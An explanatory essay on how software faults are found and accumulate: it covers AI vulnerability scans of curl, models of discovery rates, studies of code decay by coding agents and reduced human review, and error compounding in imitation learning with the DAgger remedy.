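Mythos found very little in curl. Posts collected under Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describe a scan he received on 6 May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg thought new faults were slowly becoming harder to find.

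The number of vulnerabilities in later releases nevertheless rose. The table combines Stenberg's release notes with his count for October in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The March figure is the difference between running totals.

| Release date in 2026 | Days since previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | 63 | 6 |
| 11 March | 63 | 4 |
| 29 April | 49 | 8 |
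| 24 June | 56 | 18 |
| 2 September | 70 | 9 |
| 14 October | 42 | 22 |

The 18 vulnerabilities patched in curl's June release were a record for one release. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, people found them in a community effort that followed the Mythos scan, and one had been in the code since March 2001. Curl had more vulnerabilities than the one the scan found, and the scan missed the others because of its own limits.

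The drop in September is also misleading. Stenberg and his colleagues were exhausted, so they took a holiday in July and accepted no vulnerability reports that month. On a chart of fixes, this break would look like a temporary improvement in curl.

curl's developers published nine vulnerabilities in 2025. In April 2026, Stenberg expected close to 50 for the year. By November they had confirmed 81, as he reports in posts collected under *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Only 14 of these were mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented, so Google's remedy for Android would have done much less for curl.

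OSS-Scanner is an Anthropic service that searches important open-source programs for vulnerabilities. On 5 November it sent curl's developers 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. They reached the following verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. But the scanner was good at finding mistakes, since 41 of the 45 reports identified real faults. It was poor at judging whether those mistakes affected security. Only 11 per cent of the reports identified vulnerabilities, compared with 15 or 16 per cent of those that curl had received from all sources in the spring. Part of the difference arose because the developers had recently begun to reject claims that depended on far-fetched circumstances, some of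 which they would previously have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities.

Stenberg adds that AI systems tend to find bugs that no user has run into, as Adams's data would suggest. Fixing them may therefore do little for ordinary users. Attackers can look for rare faults on purpose, but they can do little with a fault that requires a combination of settings no application uses.

Curl's severity ratings are one sign that serious vulnerabilities may be running out. In 2016, the project published 24 vulnerabilities and rated 11 of them high in severity. In 2026, it had published about 67 by mid-October and rated only one high. This comparison assumes that the developers graded both years by the same standard. The one rated high was a memory fault that Anthropic's scanner found in September. In principle, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on the user's machine, although Stenberg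 thought a successful attack unlikely.

### Stenberg's age test

In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg proposed a way to tell whether AI tools were using up the supply of bugs. If the tools could find nearly every bug, the old vulnerabilities would soon be gone and the tools would find only newly added ones. The age of vulnerabilities when they are found should therefore fall towards zero.

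curl is well suited to this test because its developers trace every confirmed vulnerability to the change that introduced it. On 30 April, Stenberg saw no fall in curl's average or median age, and concluded that it was not close to having no bugs. A week later, in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026* (2026), he called the trend "rather stable", with an average of eight years and a median of seven. He acknowledged that one project is weak evidence.

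His graph would have been slow to show a change, because it averaged all the vulnerabilities ever found in curl, of which there were 188 at the end of April. If the eight in that month's release had all been brand new, they would have lowered an average age of eight years by only about four months.

The September release allows a rough check on new finds alone, since public records show when seven of its nine vulnerabilities entered the code. Three date from the second half of 2015, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* and *CVE-2026-80230* and curl's own data. (Debian is a version of Linux that includes curl, and CVE is a public catalogue that numbers vulnerabilities.) Debian's records date *CVE-2026-80231* to June 2020, *CVE-2026-13608* to early 2022, *CVE-2026-80229* to 2023 or later, and *CVE-2026-80255* to spring 2025. The median age is about six years. Seven cases can't establish a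 trend, but they show no sign of a collapse in age. In an earlier post, *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg noted that the overall median had dipped from seven years to six and wondered whether the dip was temporary.

Even if the pool were emptying quickly, the average age of the faults found would take time to fall. Suppose that programmers add faults at a constant rate, that all faults are equally easy to find, and that the average fault is eight years old when found. If searching then becomes ten times faster, the first faults found are still eight years old on average, because they are a random sample of the old pool. The table follows from the balance equation with continuous searching and perfect repairs.

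| Years after the change | Discovery rate (before = 1) | Average age of new finds (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

After one year the discovery rate has fallen by almost two thirds from its peak, but the average age has hardly changed. Stenberg's April test came too early to rule out this kind of depletion, because he dates the surge of good AI reports to about March. The discovery rate is the more useful measure in the first year or two, and in curl it was still rising in October.

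He also suggested watching the number of bug fixes of all kinds, which should drop as bugs run out. curl's developers made four to six fixes a day in the five releases from January to September, with no clear trend. In about three weeks that autumn, they made more than 200, or about nine a day.

### More faults or more searching

Other projects saw similar increases. Stenberg collected counts from spring 2026 for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Chrome fixed 127 security flaws, up from 30. Apple fixed at least 52, up from 20, and Microsoft fixed 167, close to its record. The Linux kernel had three vulnerabilities serious enough to be given names. Developers from more than two dozen projects, including the kernel, told Stenberg that they were also getting more and better reports. He called this poll unscientific, and developers who were getting more reports were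 probably more likely to answer. The counts for Chrome, Apple and Microsoft are also weak evidence of a trend, because the number of fixes in one update depends on the release schedule, as it did with Android.

A rise in reported vulnerabilities can come from new faults, a change in what people count, or more searching. curl's age data make new faults an unlikely main cause. If programmers had suddenly begun to write worse code, or much more of it, the vulnerabilities found in 2026 should have been unusually young, but most of those in the September sample were at least four years old. Stenberg's test also has a weakness. A wave of new faults would lower the average age just as a shrinking supply of faults would, so a falling age is a good sign only if the number of discoveries is falling too.

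A wider definition of a vulnerability cannot explain the rise in curl either, because its developers narrowed theirs. They wanted to stop issuing CVE numbers for low-severity vulnerabilities, but if a project refuses a number to a real vulnerability, someone else in the CVE system can assign one. The developers instead raised the threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, so the totals for late 2026 are probably lower than they would have been under the old standard.

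The remaining explanation is that people were searching more, and there is direct evidence for this. By May, curl was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. The reports had also improved. In 2025 many described faults that AI systems had invented, and curl stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026 to discourage such reports. By spring they had almost disappeared. Ozment proposed measuring how hard vulnerabilities are to find by the reward needed to attract a report. By that measure, finding them in curl had become very easy, since people reported a record number without being paid.

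*A curl mountain movie* (Stenberg, 2026) shows how much this kind of searching can change the number of vulnerabilities known in old releases. It plots how many of the vulnerabilities known today were present in each release. At the end of June, a release from December 2013 had the most, with 101 of the 206 vulnerabilities known by then. Later releases contain fewer, with a steep drop in 2016 after a professional audit. But the whole curve rises with each new discovery, so part of the apparent improvement may disappear later, as with the figures for OpenBSD.

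Finding more faults does not necessarily lead to more attacks, and curl's record contains little evidence about attacks. Its developers had needed no emergency CVE numbers by the time they returned from their break in August. Stenberg wrote that he did not yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage during July, but that he would be surprised if they had.

### A forecast from the k/t law

The k/t law gives a forecast for a sudden increase in searching. Neither Mozilla nor Stenberg made this calculation, which extends the formula of Brady and colleagues. Suppose people have searched a program at a steady pace for t₀ years, so that they find k/t₀ vulnerabilities a year. Searching then becomes λ times faster. After another s years, they have done as much searching as they would have done in t₀ + λs years at the old pace, and each year now counts for λ years. The discovery rate is therefore

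λk/(t₀ + λs)

The rate jumps to λk/t₀, then halves in t₀/λ years. With t₀ = 20 and λ = 10, it rises tenfold and halves in two years. It is 1.7 times the old rate after ten years and returns to the old rate after 18. The faults in the earlier table, which were all equally easy to find, ran out much sooner because that pool did not include a large number of rarer faults.

The number of faults found in a period is k times the logarithm of the factor by which total searching grows. People find k × ln(20/19), or 0.051k, in the last year at the old pace and k × ln(30/20), or 0.405k, in the next year, which is 7.9 times as many. For a program like curl, with nine vulnerabilities found in the year before the change, this gives about 71 in the first year after it and 50 in the second.

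Curl's developers had confirmed 81 faults by November, close to the forecast of 71. This is weak support for the law, because nobody measured λ and a different value would have given a different forecast. The predicted fall of about 30 per cent in the second year is a better test.

The law predicts that the discovery rate is highest at the start, but curl's developers fixed 4 vulnerabilities in the March release and 22 in the October one. Delays in assessing reports may account for some of the increase. Searching probably also sped up as models improved and more people used them.

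If that continues, the number of discoveries may not fall at all. Suppose the speed of searching doubles every year. The total amount of searching eventually doubles every year as well, and the discovery rate settles at

k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

vulnerabilities a year. That is about 14 times the rate of 0.05k before the change, and it lasts until the tools stop improving or the supply of rarer faults ends. The program would be getting safer throughout, in the sense that someone using last year's tools would find less and less. Anyone who judged it only by the number of reports would see no progress. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that AI searches will reach a plateau within a few years, as fuzzing did, and this calculation implies that a plateau in discoveries need not mean that the vulnerabilities have run out.

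The law supports less optimism about attackers than Mozilla expresses. An attacker with the same tools also searches ten times faster, so on the first day they need only a tenth of the time to find a vulnerability. Developers can reduce this advantage by searching first, which is why Anthropic initially gave only selected organizations access to Mythos. But with λ = 10 and t₀ = 20, even two years of exclusive use would only halve the rate at which attackers could then find vulnerabilities with the same tool.

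Mozilla could still be right if few faults are rarer than those the new models can find, because the law would then stop holding. AI also searches partly in different places from earlier methods, while the law accounts only for faster searching. Stenberg notes that AI tools can check code for systems on which nobody has built the program, and can detect when code doesn't match the comment beside it. For faults in places that earlier testers never covered, *t* starts close to zero, so discoveries should begin with a larger burst and then fall faster than the formula predicts.

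### Too many reports to handle

Faster searching helps only if people can keep up with the reports. In October, Stenberg said that each report takes hours or days to assess. Once his team has confirmed a vulnerability, he said, the fix is usually quick, but they also have to trace the fault's origin and write an explanation for users. His talk includes an example from Contrast Security, a software company, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of fixes.

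The balance equation assumes that programmers fix a share *r* of the pool each year, however large the pool is. If they can handle only *c* faults a year and the tools find more than that, the equation becomes

yearly change in N = a − c(1 − b)

The right-hand side no longer contains N or the speed of the search. A better tool would then lengthen the queue without reducing the number of faults in the program. It might increase that number if tired developers make more mistakes in their repairs (a higher *b*) or have less time to review new code (a higher *a*).

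curl's developers were close to this limit for much of 2026. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* (2026), Stenberg wrote that security reports had kept him from reviewing other people's changes. Before the September release, the team stopped assessing reports for several days, and afterwards they returned to what he called an "extensive queue" in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* (2026). When he wrote about the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner, eleven of the bugs still needed attention.

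From 26 October, the project asked people to report low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, so that more volunteers could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time to use a known vulnerability. The project still handles more serious vulnerabilities privately.

Keeping a vulnerability secret may also protect users less than it used to. Rescorla's argument against publishing depended on other people being unlikely to find the same vulnerability. Stenberg now sees many duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on the same code. He doesn't give a rate of duplicates, but if attackers also use those tools, leaving a known fault unfixed is riskier than Rescorla assumed.

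Finally, a repaired fault still exists on every machine that runs the old version. Debian's pages covered six of the vulnerabilities fixed in curl's September release and listed five as still present in Debian's stable version. Debian had judged those five too minor for an urgent update.

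## Programs that AI agents write and keep changing

At curl, AI tools mostly reported faults and people decided what to change. In many other projects, AI agents now write the changes too. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading a program's files, editing them, running commands and checking the results. If each round of changes leaves the code a little worse, agents will add faults faster and have more trouble repairing them, so *a* in the balance equation will rise and *r* will fall.

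One reason to expect this is that an agent often starts a task with no memory of the previous one, so it builds on whatever design it finds, including its own earlier mistakes. Copying code or adding another special case is also usually easier than reorganising the program. Tests don't show which was done, because they check what the program does, not how easy it is to change. Agents can also produce changes faster than people can review them.

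AI also makes it easier to counteract this decay. Automated tests can run after every change and show when something has stopped working. A second model can review what the first one wrote. Since code now takes little effort to write, a team can also discard a tangled component and have an agent rewrite it. Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, a program grows more complex as it changes unless people work to keep it simple, and agents could do some of that work.

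### Agents that extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems with 196 steps in total. At each step, the agent received a new specification and its code from the previous step, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first wrote a tool that searches Python files. The second step added JavaScript and C++, and the fifth added Go, Rust and Java. An agent that had scattered rules for Python throughout its code would have to rework them twice.

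The agents could write their own tests, but they never saw the official tests or the results. They got no outside correction except the next specification, so each run was close to an isolated system.

No model passed every test at every step of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, had a fully correct program after 29 of the 196 steps (14.8 per cent). The share of programs that passed all the tests of core features fell from 64.6 per cent at the first step to 35.5 per cent at the last.

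Failed tests are evidence of real faults, but they don't show that worsening code caused the decline. Later steps may have been harder, and no agent began a late step from clean code for comparison. The number of fully correct programs would also fall if agents made mistakes at a constant rate and left earlier faults unrepaired. GPT 5.5 met all the new requirements of a step 28 per cent of the time. If it did so at that rate at every step, and never repaired or broke anything else, its program would be fully correct 28 per cent of the time after one step, 8 per cent after two and 2 per cent after three.

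Orlanski and colleagues therefore measured the structure of the code separately. They gave each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with every "if" and loop. "Erosion" is the share of the program's total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92, so its weight rose from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced a standard routine for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

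A second measure, "verbosity", is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. Duplication nearly doubled, while the wasteful patterns barely became more common.

The agents' code was on average twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects, and its erosion grew about five times as fast. The comparison of growth rates is weaker because the units of time differ. For the agents, one unit was a step that added a whole feature. For the human projects, it was the time between two changes sampled from the project's history, which could be a few days or many months. Up to 30 changes were sampled per project.

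Erosion hardly predicted later failures. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next step was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Program length was a better predictor, at −0.212. Erosion correlated slightly more strongly with the cost of the next step, at 0.167, but length was again the better predictor, at 0.502. Over the three to eight steps of these problems, eroded code was somewhat more expensive to extend but not measurably more likely to fail. The effect might be larger over the twenty-odd releases that Belady and Lehman studied.

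Instructions improved the code but mostly did not stop it from getting worse. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. Erosion and verbosity still tended to rise with each step, except with GPT 5.4, whose code became cleaner over time under the same instructions. GPT 5.5 also produced fewer fully correct programs, 18 instead of 29, though chance could explain much of that difference. Asking for a written plan first had similar effects.

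### Agents that receive test results

In the experiments of Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, agents did get outside correction. Each of the 100 tasks began with an old version of a real program, and the agents had to make it pass the tests of a version that people had written 233 days later on average. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements. A second agent changed the code, and the tests then ran again, for up to 20 rounds. (*SWE-CI* has since grown, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a release with 226 tasks.)

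The main danger is a regression, a change that breaks something that worked before. Most of the 20 models tested avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided them in more than half.

It is less clear whether regressions became more common as the rounds went on. They did for 12 of the 20 models, but chance alone would produce an increase in 12 or more models about a quarter of the time. For 11 models, each regression also tended to break a smaller share of the tests in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents solve the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. If so, more frequent regressions would not mean that the code itself had become harder to maintain.

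Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human version on tasks that the agents completed. Code from all 20 models did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity, although code from 15 did better on surface matters such as naming and line length. The agents changed fewer lines than people had. Chen and colleagues think the additional human changes went toward better structure, but some may have been for features that the tests did not cover.

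In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that faults compound. They grouped the history of seven open-source projects into 98 larger pieces of work, many of which depend on earlier ones, and had agents carry them out on a codebase that kept all their previous changes. The best model scored 38 per cent, whereas leading models score over 80 per cent on isolated tasks. Agents continued to add features steadily but failed to prevent regressions. Early faults spread to the work that depended on them, and agents eventually accumulated faults faster than they fixed them.

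Agents that explored the code before changing it and tested their work methodically lasted longer than those that skipped testing or relied on blind trial and error. This fits the idea that testing slows the build-up of faults, although more capable models may simply explore and test more.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar effects in ordinary projects. It compared changes in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with changes in 1,380 similar projects that had not. It identified the projects using Cursor by the configuration files that developers had added.

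Developers made 55 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) in the first month after adoption and 14.5 per cent more in the second, but there was no significant increase after that. The decline in quality lasted longer than this gain in speed. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30 per cent on average and the code's complexity by 42 per cent, and both were still higher six months after adoption. Code duplication did not change significantly.

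The developers got more warnings mainly because they had more code. With stronger controls for the growth of each codebase, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9 per cent.

He and colleagues found that projects slowed down after their complexity rose, but they estimated that it would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity to cancel the gain in speed, far more than they measured. They think the gain disappeared because many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. In observations where developers were still updating Cursor's configuration, the gain persisted.

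Code checkers can flag code that works correctly and miss serious faults. This also limits the closest thing to a study of how long faults in AI-written code survive, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). The paper traced 484,366 issues that code checkers had found in commits by AI assistants. About 89 per cent were matters of style or maintainability, but some of the others were real faults. In one, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

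Of the tracked issues, 22.7 per cent were still in the latest version of the code. If the issues were a year old on average, that would imply a half-life of less than six months, compared with the 1.7 to 2.8 years that Google calculated for vulnerabilities. But an issue also counted as gone if somebody deleted the code or changed the lines around it so much that the program could no longer match it. The figure therefore measures how quickly code changes as well as how quickly people repair it.

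### Twice the output and the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can review before merging them into the program. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of all pull requests to AI.

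The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went into the program, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix there than a new feature. He et al. call this last result only suggestive, because they could not check whether the fixes touched the same files as the AI-written changes.

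These figures reflect faults more directly than complexity does, but they cover only faults that people notice soon. Vulnerabilities in OpenBSD often lasted more than a year, and most of the faults in Adams's IBM data would almost never have appeared within two weeks. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but do not rule out a slower decline.

Even if the rate of faults per change stays constant, more changes bring in more faults. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold. If each one still brought in as many faults as before, *a* in the balance equation would be 3.1 times as large. The level at which the fault pool settles would also be 3.1 times as high, unless the company found faults faster. It may have done so, because bug fixes per developer grew more than pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes were for old faults or new ones in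 AI-written code.

The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and they could not keep up. The next table applies the company's growth and review rates to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
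| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests in total, but about nine times as many received no human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. This resembles the limit curl's developers reached.

The company relied on other models to replace human reviews. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Since reversals did not become a larger share of all pull requests, the AI reviewers may have caught the same obvious faults as people had, or the human reviews they replaced may have caught few faults. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in changes and counting how many each kind of reviewer finds. The scans of curl show that AI can find real faults, but they do not show how many it misses.

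Other studies also suggest that people review AI-written code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI had a human reviewer, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally, so it probably came from a few people who submitted many pull requests. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review.

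*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones. Light review may be one reason, although the study suggests the agents had simpler tasks. But at the company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to merge after their first human review, after adjusting for the author and the size of the change. Using AI to review code may not relieve the pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no sign that it removed their difficulties with volume.

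### Rewriting instead of repairing

Structural decay could matter less if programs are cheap to rewrite. In *SlopCodeBench*, having GPT 5.5 write a program and extend it through all its steps cost about $8 on average. At that price, a team could replace a small program whenever it became hard to change. The agents did little of this rewriting on their own, and the share of the code they changed fell from 97 per cent early in a problem to 30 per cent late in it.

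A rewrite removes old faults along with the old structure, but it introduces new faults and discards past repairs unless a test checks for the faults they fixed. In the k/t law, the testing time *t* restarts at zero for the new code. Rewriting therefore makes the most sense when tests cover nearly everything that users depend on, and the least sense for a program like curl, whose users have tested it for decades in ways that no test suite fully records.

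### Whether newer models cause less decay

All these results could soon be out of date. The Cursor study ended in August 2025, and Chen and colleagues found that newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, with the largest gains in 2026. But their score averages the program's progress towards the target version over all the rounds, so a model that writes correct code at the first attempt does well even if its code is hard to change later.

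*SlopCodeBench* allows a more direct comparison because it measured structure separately. The table lists successive models from two companies, with averages over all steps.

| Model | Steps with a fully correct program | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
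| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Newer models did not always write better code. The GPT models improved on all three measures, but the Opus models wrote slightly more eroded code with each version and were not correct more often. Even GPT 5.5 remained well above the human projects' average erosion of 0.34. Orlanski and colleagues also found that code from both companies' models got worse at a similar pace as the problems went on. They did not test Mythos Preview, the model that Mozilla used on Firefox, so a stronger model might behave differently.

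The later field study looks more encouraging than the earlier one, because the company's gain in speed was still growing after nine months, whereas the gain from Cursor disappeared after two. But the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new codebases. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. One would expect this difference if old, complex code is harder for agents to change, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain it too.

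Better models may have contributed to the company's gain, but He and colleagues could not separate the models' effect from that of developers using AI more. When they added an imaginary model release, dated August 2025, to their analysis, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did.

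## Programs that learn to drive by copying a human

A coding agent has to work with its own earlier mistakes because they are in the code it changes next. A program that drives a car has a similar problem within a single drive, because each turn of the wheel affects where the car will be when the program next steers. Errors can therefore build up even if nobody changes the program.

In imitation learning, a program (the learner) uses recordings of an expert performing a task to predict what the expert would do in each situation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem. But a good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recordings show the car there. If the learner steers slightly too far left, the car reaches a position that the recordings hardly cover. The learner's next action is then more likely to be wrong, and the car may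 drift further. Language models that read their own output could drift away from their training data in a similar way.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the distance

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability per step that the learner acts differently from the expert, measured in the positions that the expert reaches. The bound follows in three steps:

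1. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would do, so the car is in positions where ε applies. The chance of a mistake at some point in the drive is therefore at most εT.
2. After the first mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never goes, and ε gives no information about how the learner will act there. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.
3. Multiplying the two gives an expected extra cost of at most εT × T = εT².

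If errors did not compound, each mistake would affect only one step, and the expected number of bad steps would be εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1, while the bound is 10. The bound is somewhat too high because it counts the whole drive as bad even when the mistake comes in the last step. The third column below gives the expected number of bad steps if the learner has a constant chance ε of making its first mistake at each step, and every step from then on is bad.

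| Steps (T) | No compounding (εT) | No recovery after the first mistake | Bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

Doubling the length of a short drive almost quadruples the cost. The cost cannot keep growing this fast, because it can never exceed 1 per step. Once T is well above 1/ε, nearly every drive contains a mistake and the cost grows linearly.

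The bound describes a worst case. If the car always returned to its lane within five steps of a mistake, the expected cost over 100 steps would be about 0.5. But some tasks show quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. His formula gives 4.7 wrong predictions in 100 when ε = 0.001. The formula matches a process in which one slip makes all later predictions wrong until a second slip cancels it, so about half the predictions in a very long sequence are wrong.

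### Letting the learner drive while the expert corrects it

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner drives, and the computer records the positions it reaches, including those it reached by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of these positions with the action that he or she would have taken there.
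4. The computer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the researchers keep the version that performs best in validation tests.

The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first version does not fill the data with positions that later versions will never reach. The learner determines which positions enter the data, but the expert still provides the correct actions, unlike when a model trains on another model's output.

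Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. If the kart fell off, the game put it back in the centre. A human expert supplied the steering to copy, and the learner, a simple linear formula, chose its own steering five times a second from a 25 × 19-pixel image. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

With plain copying, the number of falls did not decrease as the expert supplied more laps. The laps were very similar, so extra ones taught the learner little about recovering. With an earlier method that gradually replaced the expert with a random mixture of learned versions, the learner still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

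The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could calculate the consequences of each move. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that copied it never saw how to act when right beside one and often got stuck. With DAgger, the learner travelled an average of about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 units long. DAgger helped less in a handwriting test, where the learner used its guess for one letter to help it read the next. A wrong letter changed only a small part of the next input, so errors compounded less. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent with ordinary training and 85.5 per cent with DAgger.

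### Why the expert's corrections help

DAgger measures ε in the positions that the learner itself reaches, so the estimate still applies after a mistake. To calculate the total cost, imagine that the learner drives for a while and the expert then takes over for the rest of the drive. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the learner makes a mistake in that step. Call the largest extra cost of one such mistake u, assuming that the expert drives afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the drive to the end takes T such changes, so the extra cost is at most

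uεT

If the expert can recover from any mistake with a penalty of 5, then *u* = 5, and 100 steps with ε = 0.001 add at most 0.5 to the total penalty. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, *u* can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again. In the racing game, the car could recover even from falling off the track.

DAgger therefore needs an expert throughout training, and the learner's mistakes must be ones the expert could recover from. The learner must also perform well in a wider range of positions than the expert visits, which may raise ε. The number of training rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT, and an unfinished program has to drive in each round, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road. After training, however, the learner can drive without outside correction because it has learned how to recover.

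### When plain copying is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain copying often has a better guarantee than the quadratic bound suggests. For years, researchers had taken that bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger.

They count whole drives instead of single steps. With T = 100, an ε of 0.001 could mean that the learner makes one mistake in a tenth of all drives, or that it does everything wrong in one drive out of a thousand. If the penalty for a drive with any mistake is up to 100, the expected penalty is at most 10 for the first learner and 0.1 for the second. The important quantity is therefore the share of drives with at least one mistake. This share is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving, since both pass through the same positions until they first disagree.

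Each recorded drive tests the learner's whole driving rule. A rule that goes wrong in many drives will probably disagree with at least one recording, so the learner can reject it. Suppose the learner chooses among M possible rules, one of which is exactly the expert's. After n recorded drives, with 95 per cent probability, the extra cost is at most

8T × ln(40M) ÷ n

With a million possible rules, 10,000 recorded drives and T = 100, this is about 1.4. Doubling the length of the drives only doubles this figure. The guarantee applies to a common training method that scores the learner by the probability it assigns to each of the expert's actions.

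Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, even having an expert on call cannot improve on linear growth in general. But the quadratic penalty can return in several cases:

- The learner needs a separate rule for each step instead of one rule for the whole drive.
- The expert acts partly at random.
- No rule available to the learner matches the expert exactly.

The third case is probably common when the expert is a human driver. It may also help explain why plain copying failed in the racing game, because a linear formula applied to a tiny image is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly.

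Foster and colleagues varied the length of four simulated tasks. They scaled the scores so that a constant loss meant that total error grew linearly with task length. As the tasks lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the loss did not increase for a walking figure and fell for an Atari shooting game. A car that had to avoid obstacles did slightly worse on longer drives, and a language model that had to close brackets in the right order did clearly worse on longer sequences. Foster and colleagues attribute both declines to longer tasks needing a more complex rule. The tests suited the theory because the experts were neural networks and each learner had the same design as its expert.

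### Steering is not a choice between a few actions

A driver can turn a wheel by any angle, so a learner will almost never choose exactly the expert's angle. If every difference counts as a mistake, ε is close to 1 and the bounds above are useless. The size of each error then matters, and so does whether later steps reduce or enlarge it.

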